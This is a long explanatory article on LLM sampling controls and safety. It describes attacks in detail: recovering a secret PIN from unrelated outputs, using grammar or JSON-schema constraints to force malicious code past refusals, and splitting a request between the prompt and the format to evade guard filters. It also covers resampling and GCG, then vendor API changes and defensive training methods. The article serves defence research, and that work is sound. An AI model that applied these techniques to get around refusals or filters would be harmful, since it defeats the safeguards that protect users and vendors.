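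An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need the API to return any log-probabilities at all. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of random even numbers. They then ran their own copy of the model with each candidate PIN in the prompt and calculated how likely it would have been to write the lists they had seen. The PIN with the highest total score was their guess:

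$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_i \frac{1}{T_i} \log P(y_i \mid s)$$

Here $y_i$ is a list, $T_i$ is its length in tokens and $s$ is a candidate PIN. Each list shifts the odds slightly, and the shifts add up. With about 20 lists, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities. They had already removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit, so a filter that looks for copies of the secret wouldn't have stopped them.

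This attack requires the model's weights and a good idea of the rest of the system prompt. It also worked much less well on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test a long password, which would be harder to find than a PIN because there would be too many candidates to compare.

The leak also depends on the model having many plausible answers. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly the same whatever the PIN was, and their guesses were no better than chance.

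## Can a required output format override a refusal?

A required format can override a refusal if it leaves the model no valid way to write one. In 2026 tests of five models reached through APIs, requiring answers to be valid Python raised the average share of malicious-code requests that got a harmful answer from 22% to 67%. A format can also contain harmful text that the model has to copy into its answer.

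### How a format rules out tokens

Programs that use a model's answers often need them in an exact form. A developer can supply a JSON schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and what each may hold (JSON is a common text format for data). Some services also accept a grammar, a set of rules that defines valid text, such as the rules of a programming language. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use constrained decoding to offer answers that follow a schema.

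In constrained decoding, the server keeps track of the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens at one step, the new probability of an allowed token $i$ is

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

Suppose someone describes a mole, asks whether it is cancerous, and requires the output to be either "yes" or "no". Without this requirement, the model has a 97% chance of starting to explain that it can't tell, a 2% chance of writing "no" and a 1% chance of writing "yes". With it, the chance of "no" rises to 67% and the chance of "yes" to 33%. The answer doesn't show that the two words originally had a combined probability of only 3%.

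In the three-token example from earlier, a format that rules out the refusal raises the compliant start's probability from 1.8% to 73%, about as much as adding 5 to the compliant start's logit would. But with the format, that probability would still be 73% if the refusal's logit were 50 instead of 5, because the refusal is no longer in the sum used to normalize the probabilities. Training that only makes refusals more likely therefore can't help here.

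Logit bias requires the user to pick the tokens. With a required format, the developer describes a valid answer, and the server works out which tokens to forbid at each step. This can exclude every wording of a refusal, even if the developer never thought about refusals.

A required format can suppress harmless behaviour in the same way. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied models that could call outside tools and follow a JSON schema. When both features were on, several models stopped calling tools because the schema prevented them from generating the tokens for a tool call. Their answers still matched the schema, so a developer who checked only the format would not have noticed the problem.

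### When the model may write only code

Yitong Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested the effect of a format that excludes ordinary sentences. They took 182 requests for malicious code from the RMCBench benchmark and 320 from MalwareBench. Ten models answered each request with and without a standard Python grammar, which contained nothing harmful. The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the code did what was requested.

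The table shows results on RMCBench for six of the models.

| Model | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, with grammar | Does what was asked, no grammar | Does what was asked, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.8% | 66.3% | 13.7% | 31.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 85.5% | 17.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26.9% | 82.8% | 23.3% | 62.1% |
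| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 59.9% | 92.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 36.5% | 38.8% |

The experiment isolates the grammar's effect fairly well, because the request stayed the same and only the decoding rule changed. The grammar made the largest difference to models that had refused most of the requests without it. Llama 3 8B had already answered most of them, so there were few refusals for the grammar to override.

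The grammar can increase harmful answers without producing more useful malware. On MalwareBench, it raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were harmful from 48.7% to 70.1%, but the share that did what was asked fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. The judge decided whether code did what was asked by reading it, which is weaker evidence than running it. When people checked 100 answers, they agreed with the judge on harmfulness 87% of the time. Errors at that rate can't explain the jump in harmful answers for MiniMax-M2.7, but they leave the exact size of the smaller increases uncertain.

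GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to the grammar by writing a program that did nothing. This was safe, but it depended on one narrow kind of code. With a stricter grammar that excluded such code, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

### When the format carries the request

A format can also require fixed text, such as a label or a version number, so whoever writes the format can put words into the model's answer. If those words are a harmful request and the start of a compliant reply, they work much like a prefill, and shallow alignment makes the model likely to continue the reply. This problem is separate from the one with code grammars because the format may still leave room for a refusal later.

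Shuoming Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, call the format a "control plane", a channel that shapes the answer but content filters may not read. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the version published in 2026. Their simpler attack sends a harmless prompt and puts the whole harmful request in the format. On AdvBench, it succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time against nine models protected by a prompt filter. The filter made no difference to this attack, although it cut the success rates of five prompt-based attacks on Llama 3.1 8B to below 1%.

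A filter that reads the format catches this attack easily, so the researchers also tried splitting the request between the prompt and the format. Neither part looks harmful alone, and the model has to put them together. These are success rates on AdvBench, judged by GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 3 as the filter that inspected the format:

| Model | Plain request | Request in format | Request in format, inspected | Split request | Split request, inspected |
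|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 98.5% | 96.8% |

Without inspection, the split request also succeeded on 96.0% of AdvBench for GPT-5, 99.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The increase is unknown because the researchers did not report plain-request rates for these four models. Average success rates across all five benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT) were similar, between 94.3% and 99.5%.

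It's unclear how much of this success comes from constrained decoding. Splitting a request also disguises it, and disguised requests can get past a model's refusals even without a required format. The published comparisons lack a useful control, which would put both parts into an ordinary prompt and leave the format free. The results are good evidence that filters miss split requests, but weaker evidence that the enforced format makes the model comply.

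The simpler attack has less of this problem because the format forces the harmful text into the answer. It worked about equally well with two programs for running models and two for enforcing formats, so a bug in one of them is an unlikely cause. In a case study of the open model Phi-3.5-MoE, requiring JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal, even before any harmful text was added to the format.

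Extra safety training helps, but adding a jailbreak prompt to the attack can undo much of the benefit. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of the simpler attack from 84% to 32%. Combining the attack with a jailbreak prompt raised the rate to 78%, even with the circuit breakers. The jailbreak prompt alone succeeded only 6% of the time.

### Leaving room for a refusal

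If a required format excludes refusals, an API can let the model refuse outside it. OpenAI has done this for JSON schemas since it launched Structured Outputs in 2024. Its guide *Structured outputs* explains that a refusal doesn't have to follow the developer's schema, and *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that programs can detect.

Anthropic introduced schema-constrained answers in a public beta in November 2025, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). If Claude refuses for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the API returns the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. The request still returns an ordinary success code, so a program has to check the stop reason before parsing the answer as JSON. The schema also doesn't apply to Claude's reasoning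 before the answer. Free reasoning can help a model identify a harmful request, but the model still needs a way to refuse in the answer itself.

Harmful text in a required format can prevent a refusal even when the model has a way to refuse. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which already supported OpenAI's separate refusals. The simpler attack still succeeded on every AdvBench request when nothing inspected the format, because the text the model was forced to write made a refusal unlikely.

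The documentation doesn't settle whether the Python grammar can override a refusal by GPT-5, because OpenAI's guide describes refusals for JSON schemas, not code grammars. Neither study tested Claude. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues left it out because Anthropic's API didn't offer schema-constrained output at the time, though it now does.

Developers can also include a way to decline in the format, such as a "none of these" option, but models may not use it reliably. Lee (2026) tested this in *Repair, Not Improvement* with harmless requests in English and Korean, using three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model had to choose from ten tools or answer "None", which was the correct answer for 200 requests. On those requests, the required format clearly lowered accuracy compared with free answers in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points.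 There was no clear change in the other two.

Part of that drop came from limiting the models to one line, not from the list of options, and larger models may do better. But the format made the models better at picking a tool when one was needed, so a developer who tested only those cases would see an improvement. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar drop for Qwen2.5-3B, from 83.6% to 60.9%, on a test of whether a model declines when no tool fits.

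Another option is to let the model answer freely first and apply the format afterwards. Li and colleagues restored tool calls this way, separating tool use from writing the formatted answer. The same approach should let a model refuse before any format applies. However, it adds a step, and a vendor would have to impose it because an attacker wouldn't choose it.

### Training a model to fail safely in code

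People who run open-weight models can remove any special route for refusals, so Yitong Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model itself safe when it can write only code. They trained models to prefer an ordinary refusal when possible, and otherwise to prefer harmless, unrelated code over malicious code. They varied the harmless examples widely so that an attacker couldn't exclude them all with a slightly stricter grammar.

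The researchers compared this with conventional training, which taught the models to prefer refusals over malicious code. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across the two malicious-code benchmarks, with the Python grammar on.

| Model | No extra training | Refusal training | Training with harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
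| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Without the grammar, refusal training cut Qwen2.5-Coder's rate of harmful answers from 28.4% to 5.4%, but most of that benefit disappeared when the grammar excluded refusals. Refusal training helped the other two models more, probably because it also made malicious code less likely. Teaching a model what to write when it can't refuse was far more effective.

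After this training, the share of ordinary programming tasks that Llama 3 8B solved on the first try fell from 53.7% to 46.9%. The share fell only slightly for Qwen2.5-Coder and rose for Qwen2.5. A user whose legitimate request looked malicious could also receive unrelated code with no explanation, which is more confusing than a refusal.

The researchers then let an attacking model rewrite the grammar for up to ten rounds. The rate of harmful answers stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures probably understate the risk, because the researchers counted only the answer from the last round, whereas a real attacker would keep a harmful answer from any round.

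### Inspecting the format and the finished answer

A vendor can run the same safety checks on formats as on prompts. This works well when the format contains the whole request. Llama Guard detected 97.7% of these attacks, and GPT-4o detected all of them. The checks are much less effective when the attacker splits the request between the prompt and the format. In the main version of the split attack, GPT-4o detected 8.1% of requests when it inspected the format alone and 24.2% when it inspected the prompt and format together. Detection fell to 5.3% when the attacker sent the two parts in separate turns.

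Shuoming Zhang and colleagues therefore report a 75.8% success rate against their strongest guard. That figure is the share of attacks the guard missed, so it is accurate only if nearly every missed attack would succeed. This is a reasonable assumption for GPT-4o, where the attack almost always worked, but with the same guard, far fewer attacks would succeed on a model that often fails to put the request back together. On Llama 3 8B, the split attack succeeded only 24% of the time even without a guard.

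Guards could do better by reading the whole conversation. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical because the guard would have to recheck a long history at every turn. A vendor could reduce this work by keeping a record of earlier formats and checking it only when a new one arrives, though the guard would still have to work out what the formats mean together.

Checking the finished answer avoids that problem, because the harmful content has to appear there wherever the request was hidden. The researchers object that such checks are slow and costly, and that a harmful answer can look identical to a record from legitimate safety testing. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because working instructions for a weapon are dangerous in either case. A vendor could block both and give approved testers separate access. The study's guards inspected only prompts and formats,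 so it doesn't measure how many attacks an output check would stop.

Current API documentation describes some output checks, although Shuoming Zhang and colleagues say that major APIs often omit them. OpenAI warns that a content filter can stop an answer partway, leaving incomplete JSON. Classifiers can also stop Claude while it is writing an answer, and the API then returns "refusal" as the stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

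It's hard to tell whether vendors have fixed the specific weaknesses. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues informed OpenAI and Google in early 2025 and say that any fixes in their systems are "not visible to us". The maintainers of XGrammar, a widely used open-source program for constrained decoding, acknowledged the vulnerability. Yitong Zhang and colleagues, whose results for GPT-5 are more recent, report no response from any vendor.

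## Which sampling controls do vendors offer, and why?

The newest hosted models give users very little control over how tokens are chosen. As of December 2026, Anthropic's current models reject any change to temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't support custom temperatures, custom top-p values or log-probabilities. At least two of Google's Gemini models accept temperature, top-p and top-k in a request, but these settings have no effect. People who run open-weight models still control every step of token selection.

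The vendors have said little about why they removed these controls. Their documents mostly tell developers what to use instead. The removals block some attacks, but they also make outside testing harder, and they don't stop anyone from sending the same request again.

### What each vendor accepts

| Setting | Claude 4.7 and later (from April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (from September 2026) | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, reasoning off (from September or October 2026) | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | Open-weight models in vLLM |
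|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Error | Not supported | 0 to 2 | Ignored | Yes |
| Top-p | Error | Not supported | Yes | Ignored | Yes |
| Top-k | Error | Not offered | Not offered | Ignored | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | Not offered | Not supported | Up to 20 per position | Unclear | Whole vocabulary |
| Logit bias | Not offered | −100 to 100 listed | −100 to 100 listed | Unclear | Yes |
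| Prefill | Error | Not offered | Not offered | Unclear | Yes |
| Answers per request | 1 | Up to 128 listed | Up to 128 listed | Unclear | Up to 16,384 by default |

"Listed" means that the setting appears in the general reference for OpenAI's chat API, but support differs between models. Microsoft said in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models didn't support logit bias, so the GPT-6 models may reject it too. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for the release of GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 records changes to how the API handles reasoning and instructions, but none to sampling.

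The Google column is based on less evidence. The table lists the two Gemini models that Google names in its migration guide, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog for software developers. Google also calls the three settings "deprecated and ignored" in its documentation for app developers. Google Cloud still describes settings that return more information about an answer's tokens, but support may vary between Gemini models.

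The older models Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are exceptions to the first column because they still accept temperature, top-p and top-k from programs that use an older version of Anthropic's API. The version released on 21 October 2026 rejects all three settings on every model, even at their default values, according to Anthropic's *API versions*. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, supports the new version only for Claude 4.7 and later, so its customers can still use the settings on older models.

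The last column applies to people who run vLLM themselves. A company that hosts open-weight models for others decides which of these controls to offer, so its customers may have fewer.

### How the settings disappeared

The clearest case of vendors restricting a control to protect their models came in 2024. In 2023, many commercial APIs returned token probabilities and let users set a logit bias. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues showed that these two features together exposed part of a model's parameters.

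OpenAI's reasoning models supported fewer settings than its earlier models. Microsoft's 2025 list of unsupported settings includes temperature, top-p, log-probabilities and logit bias. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned some log-probabilities, but requests for them from other GPT-5 models failed with the message that reasoning models don't support them. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, GPT-5.2 allowed temperature, top-p and log-probabilities only when reasoning was off.

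The same rule applies to GPT-6. OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, so those models still offer the settings. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they don't offer the settings.

Anthropic removed its controls in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, let developers set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model to reject prefills. Opus 4.7, from 16 April 2026, rejected any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k.

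Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In August, it also removed the three settings from its Python library, a few months before the new API version rejected them everywhere.

Since September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have also returned an error when a developer tries to force a tool call. Forcing a call prevented the model from answering in ordinary text, which is where it would normally decline a request. Developers can still require that any call the model chooses to make follows a schema.

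### An error in one place and silence in another

A developer who sends a temperature of 0.5 directly to Claude Opus 4.7 gets an error. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many vendors, but the temperature has no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. Google's two Gemini models ignore the settings even when developers call them directly.

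Ignoring the setting keeps old programs running, but it can invalidate an experiment. Suppose a researcher uses OpenRouter to measure how often Opus 4.7 refuses at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. All three sets of answers come from the same default distribution, so the refusal rates will differ only by chance. The researcher could easily conclude that temperature doesn't affect this model's refusals, even though the experiment never changed it.

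A tester can use a harmless prompt to check whether a service ignores the temperature setting. The tester first finds a question that, when sent without any settings, gets each of two one-word answers about half the time, then sends it 20 times with a temperature of 0. If the setting works, nearly all the answers should agree. If the service ignores it, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1 in 500,000.

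This check works for temperature, but testing top-p or logit bias would require a different one. Researchers who publish results on hosted models should therefore report the settings they sent, the service that handled their requests, and the dates of those requests.

### The watermark and its exception

Anthropic also uses the random choices in sampling to watermark text. Its models launched since August 2026 put a statistical pattern in their text that readers can't see but that someone with a secret key can detect. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the principle.

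When several words would fit equally well, software normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine the pick instead. Each choice still looks random to a reader, but in a long passage, someone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than expected by chance.

A watermark that uses a key to choose between words works only where the sampling settings leave more than one option. Suppose the next word is "cold" with a probability of 55% or "chilly" with a probability of 45%. At a temperature of 1, the key can determine which one appears. Greedy decoding always picks "cold", and so does sampling with a top-p of 0.5, so the key has no effect. If a user applies such settings throughout an answer, the answer may contain no watermark.

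On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that three older models now carried the watermark, but that text from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might lack it when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for six models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5.

The watermark would fail under greedy decoding because there are no random choices, but this doesn't fully explain the warning. A temperature of 0.9 leaves nearly all of the choices open, so the watermark should still work. The exception may partly reflect how Anthropic's software handles requests with custom settings, or it may just be cautious wording.

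The watermark can help trace harmful text after a model has written it, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse. Thoroughly rewriting the text removes the watermark.

### Stated reasons and likely reasons

| Change | What the vendor has said | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google restrict their APIs in 2024 | A response to the reported leak of parameters | None needed |
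| OpenAI withholds log-probabilities when a model reasons | The setting isn't supported | Protection against copying, safety |
| OpenAI fixes temperature and top-p when a model reasons | The settings aren't supported | Quality of reasoning, safety |
| Anthropic removes temperature, top-p and top-k | They no longer apply to current models, and prompting should replace them | Simplicity, reliable watermarks, safety |
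| Anthropic removes prefills | Developers should use structured outputs or the system prompt | Safety |

A vendor may withhold log-probabilities to make its model harder to copy. A competitor who trains a model on another model's answers normally sees only the token chosen at each position. With 20 log-probabilities per position, the competitor also sees the probabilities the original model assigned to alternative tokens, and so gets much more information from the same number of requests.

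Anthropic clearly worries about copying. It never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, and it blocks some requests under its rules against reverse engineering or duplicating its models' outputs. If copying were OpenAI's only concern, it would probably withhold log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna as well. Concern about copying also doesn't explain why a vendor would remove the temperature setting, which by itself reveals nothing about the model's probabilities.

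For temperature and top-p, protecting the quality of reasoning is a better explanation of OpenAI's rule, because OpenAI allows both settings when reasoning is off. A bad setting is riskier in a longer text. If it adds a 1-in-10,000 chance per token of sending the model off course, a 300-token answer has about a 3% chance of going wrong, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning have an 86% chance. Qwen's warning against greedy decoding shows that the concern is real, though OpenAI hasn't given it as the reason.

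That explanation doesn't work as well for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 reasons before answering only if the developer asks for it, as Anthropic's migration guide explains, but it rejects the settings either way. The October API version even blocks them on older models that can still use them. It looks more like Anthropic wants one simple interface for all models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* supports that reading by describing the affected settings as ones "that no longer apply to current models".

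The watermark may also have been part of the reason. Fixed settings remove the exception that affects the six older models, and Anthropic signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content only three months after it released Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.7 didn't carry the watermark until November. Anthropic gives the EU AI Act as its reason for the watermark but hasn't connected the watermark to the removal of the settings.

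Safety is a weak explanation for why Anthropic removed the temperature setting. Claude's API had accepted only temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, so an attacker couldn't raise the temperature above the default. The removal mainly stops users from lowering the temperature, and lower temperatures usually make refusals more consistent. OpenAI's API accepts temperatures up to 2, so fixing the temperature removes more risk there.

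Removing prefills, by contrast, blocks an attack that had worked on every Claude model Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. Structured outputs cover many of the harmless uses of prefills, such as making an answer begin with valid JSON, so Anthropic could gain some safety with little disruption for most developers. Safety very likely played some part in the decision, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in its advice to developers.

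### What attackers can still do

A model with fixed settings still samples its responses, so an attacker can repeat a request until a response begins by complying. The default temperature of 1 is close to the worst setting for this kind of attack, judging by Beyer and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

Attacks that change the prompt, such as Best-of-N, also still work when a vendor restricts sampling settings, because most of their randomness comes from the prompt. An attacker can also use log-probabilities from an open-weight model to develop a prompt and then try it on a hosted model, though such prompts often work less well on a different model.

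The watermark might affect plain resampling. If the key and the preceding words fully determined every choice, the same prompt would always produce the same answer, and resending it would be useless. Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover this case. Even if the watermark did make repeated answers more alike, an attacker could get around that by changing the prompt slightly each time.

Price can also encourage retries. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that were refused before Claude had written anything. In September it started charging again for three categories, including biology, where it finds few false alarms. Other early refusals remain free, so an attacker seeking help with cybersecurity, for example, may pay nothing for attempts that Anthropic's safety classifiers block before Claude starts writing. Anthropic charges the usual price when Claude writes the refusal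 itself. The policy also benefits developers whose harmless requests trigger the classifiers.

Users can also restrict what a model writes by requiring a format. GPT-6 still supports answers that follow a JSON schema, and OpenAI lets developers define a grammar for a tool's input, according to its chat reference. These features are much more useful to ordinary developers than temperature, which may be why vendors have kept them. Users would therefore still have some control over which tokens are allowed if vendors removed logit bias.

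Users can also get the extra settings by choosing an older model, though an attacker who does this gives up some capability. This option will disappear as vendors retire the models. Anthropic has scheduled Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement in January 2027 and plans to keep Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until at least February.

### What developers lose

The changes can break working programs. One developer who moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 complained in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* of "more gotchas than the announcement implied", including errors when a request includes custom sampling settings. Developers can easily delete the settings from a request, but replacing their effects is harder.

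Without log-probabilities, a developer can estimate a classifier's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting the labels. If the true probability of a label is 90%, estimating it to within 6 percentage points takes about 100 answers, which costs roughly 100 times as much as reading one log-probability.

Losing log-probabilities matters less for reasoning models. Once a model has reached a conclusion, it may give the final label a probability near 100% even if another chain of reasoning would have led to a different label. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw something similar with refusals. Log-probabilities for the final answer would miss most of that uncertainty, so the developer would have to sample several chains anyway.

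Reproducibility suffers in a similar way. Anthropic is right that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers, but in Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer was a better guide to the model's usual behaviour at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. A developer checking whether a new prompt has broken something now needs to sample more answers to be equally sure.

Lower temperatures and tighter top-p values could also make a product safer. The developer of a chatbot for children might want the model to avoid unlikely tokens, even if the answers become a little dull. If the vendor fixes these settings, the developer has to rely on the vendor's choice, prompting and filters. The vendor may already remove very unlikely tokens, but users can't see or change this.

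### What researchers lose

Log-probabilities help testers notice when a vendor has changed a model without announcing it. Suppose a change raises the chance that a model complies with a request from 1% to 2%. A tester who counts answers needs about 2,300 answers from before the change and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If compliance depends on the first token, the log-probability of that token rises from −4.6 to −3.9, which a tester could see in a few requests.

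OpenAI's chat API can return a system fingerprint, a label that developers can monitor for changes to the system behind the model. This helps developers track ordinary updates, but it depends on OpenAI changing the label whenever something relevant changes, so an outside auditor would want independent evidence.

Auditors also lose the most efficient ways to study rare failures. The search tool by Lin and colleagues needs control over every step, and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues relied mostly on log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, an outsider would have to sample millions of answers to find a behaviour that occurs once in a million, while the vendor can calculate its probability directly.

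Fixed settings make it easier to test what ordinary users will encounter. An auditor of Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has to check whether refusals fail at other combinations of temperature and top-p, because users can't select them. The auditor can instead test more requests and collect more answers at the settings in use. This is an advantage of a closed API, but only for auditors who can afford enough answers.

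Retiring old models adds to the problem, because researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". Most of the Claude models in the published tests of sampling and prefills, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, are already retired.

### Restricted access as a middle course

A vendor could offer sampling controls only to approved researchers. They could see log-probabilities, choose from a range of temperatures and use fixed seeds, while the vendor could check their identities and limit what they publish. This would preserve most of the protection against copying and misuse, since few people would have access and the vendor would know who they were.

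Vendors already offer some models and tools only to users who qualify. Researchers can apply to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program to keep using retired models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic offers its watermark detector to eligible organisations, including independent researchers, regulators and fact-checkers. It also reserves the Mythos models for verified organisations, while OpenAI has approval schemes for its specialised biology and cybersecurity models.

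These programmes control access to models and tools, but they don't publicly promise log-probabilities or custom sampling. Access to a retired model may be useful for research on sampling, because some of those models accepted the old settings. But audits usually examine how a current model behaves, and access to a retired one can't show that.

The main weakness of restricted access is that the vendor decides who gets it. A company might reject the researchers most likely to embarrass it, or approve them too late for them to test a model before its release. Publishing the criteria and having an outside body handle applications would reduce this problem. Vendors could also give more people access to less sensitive measurements, such as log-probabilities for a fixed set of harmless test prompts. That would let outsiders detect many unannounced changes to a model while giving competitors and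 attackers very little useful information.

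## Which defences hold when the sampling settings change?

Extra training can make a model keep refusing harmful requests at sampling settings that would otherwise make it comply, although optimized prompts and repeated attempts can still succeed. Checks that run alongside the model should work at any setting, because they examine the text regardless of how each token was chosen. But an attacker can keep trying until a check makes a mistake, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the checks off.

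### Teaching a model to return to a refusal

If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, an obvious remedy is to teach the model to stop after a bad start. Qi and colleagues did this to Llama 2 7B Chat with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to write the refusal straight after the request. In the other half, the request came with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse from there. The training minimized

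$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid u)\right]$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ is the refusal. In the second term, $u$ is a harmless instruction and $y$ is the original model's answer to it, which keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting.

This training also helped against attacks that don't rely on changing the sampling settings. A 40-token harmful prefill produced harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%, and the success rate of GCG on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's general quality dropped slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model's answers falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

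Recovery training protects less well when the prefilled text is longer than the prefills used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training and started its response with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The original model almost never refused, so the training still helped, but an attacker who can prefill a response can also use a longer prefill.

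Drawing many samples also helps an attacker who optimizes the prompt. When Beyer and colleagues used GCG prompts on a recovery-trained Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 4% with one sampled answer per prompt to 52% with 50. Prompts that only made the first token unpredictable had similar success rates of 1% and 55%. A tester who sampled one answer per prompt would have thought the model was almost immune to both attacks.

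Beyer and colleagues suspect that the training covered too narrow a range of harmful openings. The harmful answers used for training came from a single jailbroken model, so they tend to open in similar ways. An optimized prompt can produce openings the model never learned to recover from. Circuit breakers resisted the same GCG attack better, with the attack succeeding 2% of the time for one answer and 11% for 50. But they were tested on Llama 3 8B, so the comparison is partly between two different base models.

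### Training against disturbances inside the model

In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's hidden states to push it towards a harmful answer, and trains it to refuse anyway. The idea is that many different attacks push the hidden states in similar directions, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate each prompt or opening.

Lin and colleagues ran their search tool on a model trained this way. At the default settings it found no harmful answers to the 128 prompts, and with a top-k of 5 it found harmful answers to three (2.3%). By comparison, the same search with top-k had succeeded on over 90% of prompts for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

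The test also covered only one alternative setting, with a ten-minute limit per prompt. Some of the searches may have run out of time, so the zero result doesn't mean that no harmful answer exists. The test didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests, so the defence's effect on ordinary users is unclear.

### Answering a safer question

Recovery training still relies on a refusal, so it fails if the user suppresses its words. Strategic Deflection, a method from Rachidy and colleagues, instead teaches a model to answer a harmless question on the same subject. If asked how to steal from a museum, the model would explain how museums protect their collections.

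The training data came from 100 harmful requests and 34 compliant openings. For each combination, the researchers produced two answers that began with the same opening. One went on to give harmful help, and the other went on to answer a harmless version of the question. Because the openings match, the model can't learn the difference from the first few tokens. The training minimizes the average of

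$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid p) - \beta \log \pi(y^- \mid p)\right) - \lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid p)$$

Here $p$ is the harmful request, $y^+$ is the harmless answer, $y^-$ is the harmful one, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term widens the gap between the two answers, and the second directly makes the harmless one more likely.

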